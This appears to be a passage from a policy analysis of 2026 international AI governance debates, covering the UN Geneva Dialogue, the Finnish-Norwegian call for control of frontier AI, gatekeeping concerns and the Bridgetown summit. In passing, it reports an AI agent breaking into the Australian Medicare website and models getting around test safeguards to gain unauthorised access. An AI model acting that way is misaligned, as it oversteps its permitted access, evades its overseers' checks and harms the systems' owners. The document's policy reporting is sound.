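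The demand on impunity belongs to the accountability agenda, and the one on public computing power belongs to the development agenda. None of the five demands mentions loss of control or weapons. But the coalitions' argument starts from the same concentration of power that Futerman blamed for both catastrophe and everyday harm. They say that American and Chinese corporations control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity.

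### Did the separate sessions matter?

Dividing the themes could have done harm if it had caused an important question to be missed. For example, if a frontier laboratory's agent broke into a foreign government's website, the safety session would cover how to prevent another break-in, and the human rights session would cover who was accountable for the first. OpenAI's agent had entered the Australian Medicare website less than three weeks before the Geneva sessions, but OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach, so nobody there could have raised it.

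eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* shows that the sessions on opportunities and on AI divides ran at the same time on the first afternoon, so a country that had sent only one diplomat had to choose between them.

There is little sign that the divide changed the outcome, largely because delegates did not negotiate a declaration and so did not have to trade wording on accountability for wording on safety. Instead, the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary. According to CADE, which supports civil society groups in digital policy, the summary's recurring themes were AI divides, capacity, human rights, children and cooperation. CADE's list does not include control of frontier models. Safety had its own session, so governments' preference for capacity-building explains the omission better than the timetable does.

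Participants also raised safety and accountability together when they had the chance. At the 8 July meeting of 180 people from civil society, government and industry, those in a session on human rights wanted developers to be required to keep their systems controllable, and they wanted liability for harm caused by AI and remedies for the people harmed. Their main complaint about the UN was that nobody could tell how their contributions affected the results.

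Some participants in a later Brookings discussion were more hopeful about the UN. They thought the panel's report had moved the UN beyond capacity-building into safety and security, and more than one saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for southern governments to shape global AI governance. Others found the Dialogue abstract.

### The September call for control

The argument became more concrete at the General Assembly in September. That week, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

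On 21 September, Finland and Norway published an appeal that President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reproduces with its signatories. The leaders wrote that capable systems had recently got around test safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and give evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
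2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a threshold of capability.

The first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the presidents of Kenya and South Africa and leaders from Bahrain, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. All five countries belong to the Group of 77. Australia's prime minister also signed, the same month his government learned of the Medicare breach. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission supported the call. Frontier safety therefore had southern support from the start, but the United States and China, where nearly all the leading developers are based,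 were not among the original signatories.

The call only partly serves accountability. Incident reports and independent evaluation would help a forum ask questions, but the text does not cover liability or redress. It also leaves unclear who would make testing "mandatory", which matters because a company can remove a requirement it wrote into its own protocol.

Two days later, the heads of the companies made their own appeals. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI," according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Altman had come to speak at a Security Council meeting on AI. Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026) reports that Guterres warned the same day against "a race to the bottom on AI safety".

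Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his country took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI. But he added a condition, quoted by Jahangir and Hendrix: "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping."

### How a slowdown could become gatekeeping

Dar's warning is short, but one can spell out the argument behind it:

1. A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build the most capable models.
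2. To slow them down, somebody has to decide which models are too dangerous to train or release, and who may use them in the meantime.
3. Only people with the expertise and computing power to test the models can make that decision well, and most of them work in the same companies and countries.
4. Those companies and governments can keep using the restricted models themselves.
5. Everyone else has to wait, and falls further behind in wealth and security.
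6. A safety rule has then become a way to control who gets the technology.

The worry is easy to understand after June 2026, when the American government forced Anthropic to take its latest models offline to comply with export controls that the company did not think were warranted. President Macron of France welcomed the recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist", according to the trade publication Capacity (*AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*). Digital Watch (2026) commented that the politics of AI would increasingly concern who controls access to a model, as well as what the model can do.

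The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an older precedent. It lets five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons, at least for now, while other members renounce them and accept inspections. In return, those members are supposed to get help with peaceful nuclear technology. Pakistan never joined the treaty and considers it discriminatory, so it has good reason to ask who would decide the exceptions in an agreement on AI.

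### What supporters of a slowdown can answer

A slowdown can narrow or widen the gap, depending on what it limits. Suppose the leading companies are two years ahead of everyone else. If they stop improving their models for a year while others continue, their lead shrinks to one year. If an agreement sets the same ceiling for everybody, the others can catch up to it. But the gap grows if the leaders hold back only releases and keep training and using better models in private. The argument therefore depends heavily on its fourth step, which an agreement could address by limiting training and internal use as well as release.

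Developing countries would also suffer if nobody slowed down, because their defences against attack are weaker. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six.

The United States restricted Anthropic's models in June, when there was no international agreement on pacing, so refusing to make one will not prevent gatekeeping. An agreement could at least require a government to give reasons for a restriction, set an end date and let other countries challenge it.

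Some people who warn about gatekeeping oppose nearly all regulation. Kratsios had made a similar argument in New Delhi while promoting American exports. But Dar did not reject pacing, and his condition is reasonable. It is a strong objection to a slowdown that the leading companies and their governments design alone, but a much weaker one to a common ceiling that other countries can help monitor.

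### China's cooperation organisation

China offers developing countries a way around American gatekeepers. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. At the annual AI conference there, the Chinese government also released an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security.

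*China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) describes the offer as training and infrastructure, combined with a bid for more influence over global governance. The offer appeals to governments that see early regulation as a threat. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said at the conference that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning", because countries first had to be able to take part in the AI economy.

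A second supplier weakens the first one's power. If Washington withdraws a model, a ministry that can switch to a Chinese one loses less. But the ministry is protected only while it can switch back. Once it has trained its staff and built its data centres around Chinese systems, China could control its access instead.

The United States has its own group. In June, 34 other countries joined it in a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI, at a summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and minerals. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined the initiative that month, as did Germany and the Netherlands, so it includes countries from both North and South. Rivalry between the United States and China may now do more to split global governance than the dispute over safety and accountability.

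China is also interested in shared testing. In Geneva, a Chinese government research academy invited organisations around the world to pool their benchmarks and methods for evaluating models. Pooling them could reduce costs for countries without their own testers, but a buyer choosing between American and Chinese models would want test results from an organisation that sells neither.

### Designs that might meet both concerns

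Shared testing would address the third step of the gatekeeping argument. Institutes in several regions would test the same model using common methods and publish the results, so that a decision to restrict it would not depend on claims by the developer or its government. Finland and Norway asked for trusted evaluation in every region, and participants at the Geneva meeting of 8 July did not want safety expertise to be concentrated in the West. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI is preparing its own safety report, which it intends to publish in time for the 2027 summit.

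Guaranteed access would address the fourth and fifth steps. Suppose an agreement delays the release of a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in banking software. During the delay, approved security teams in every region could use the model on the developer's computers to repair their own banks' systems. A bank in Karachi would get the same head start as one in London, and nobody outside the company would hold a copy of the model. Each additional user would make misuse more likely, so the teams would need supervision. Guaranteed access would protect the teams' countries from attack but would not give them the model's economic benefits.

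A more ambitious proposal, in a memo presented by Uppsala University (2026), is for mid-sized economies to pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive frontier models. This would spare them the choice between depending on foreign systems and falling behind. But another frontier laboratory could intensify the race that safety advocates want to slow, and a small, poor country with little to contribute might only exchange one supplier for another.

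Barbados and the UN hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November, where several of these ideas came together. *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), a Chinese report on the meeting, puts attendance at more than 250 and records Prime Minister Mia Mottley's view that safety and inclusion are inseparable. She argued that a country cannot protect its people unless it can understand and regulate AI systems.

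Mottley had asked the General Assembly for a part in making the rules, and in Bridgetown she was more specific about what they should contain. She agreed that if an AI agent broke into a Barbadian bank, the laboratory behind it should have to pay. She also wanted her government to have a "kill switch" to shut out a laboratory's models in a crisis, and said this had to be a condition of sale.

Her answers combine frontier safety and accountability better than the Finnish and Norwegian call does, since one would limit the damage and the other would compensate the victim. But they would be hard to enforce. A switch in a sales contract would stop a service Barbados had bought, but not an agent attacking from abroad or an open model criminals had already copied. Australia had not bought the agent that entered the Medicare website. A small country would also struggle to collect damages from a foreign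 company without a treaty or a court with power over the company's assets.

In a video message, Macron proposed stronger pressure on companies by requiring them to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before they could enter a market. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. Europe could plausibly impose such a condition, but Barbados would need to act with many other countries.

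Guterres asked member states to begin work on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. It would include common approaches to testing, independent oversight of advanced models, basic transparency and support for countries that cannot carry out these measures alone. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted it within a year. Gill had explained beforehand that countries could use the framework to build their own safety institutions, but that it would not be a treaty or regulation. This makes it easier for governments to accept, but also for companies to ignore.

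The summit's final text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the Global South's AI capacity. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips and an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Guterres had earlier suggested a $3 billion fund for AI capacity in developing countries, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*. The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome, so these remain requests.

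The industry is also divided. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX want to slow AI development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. In September, President Trump had several top executives sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation.

Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the framework. Governments can take it up at the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, which is the last one the General Assembly has authorised.
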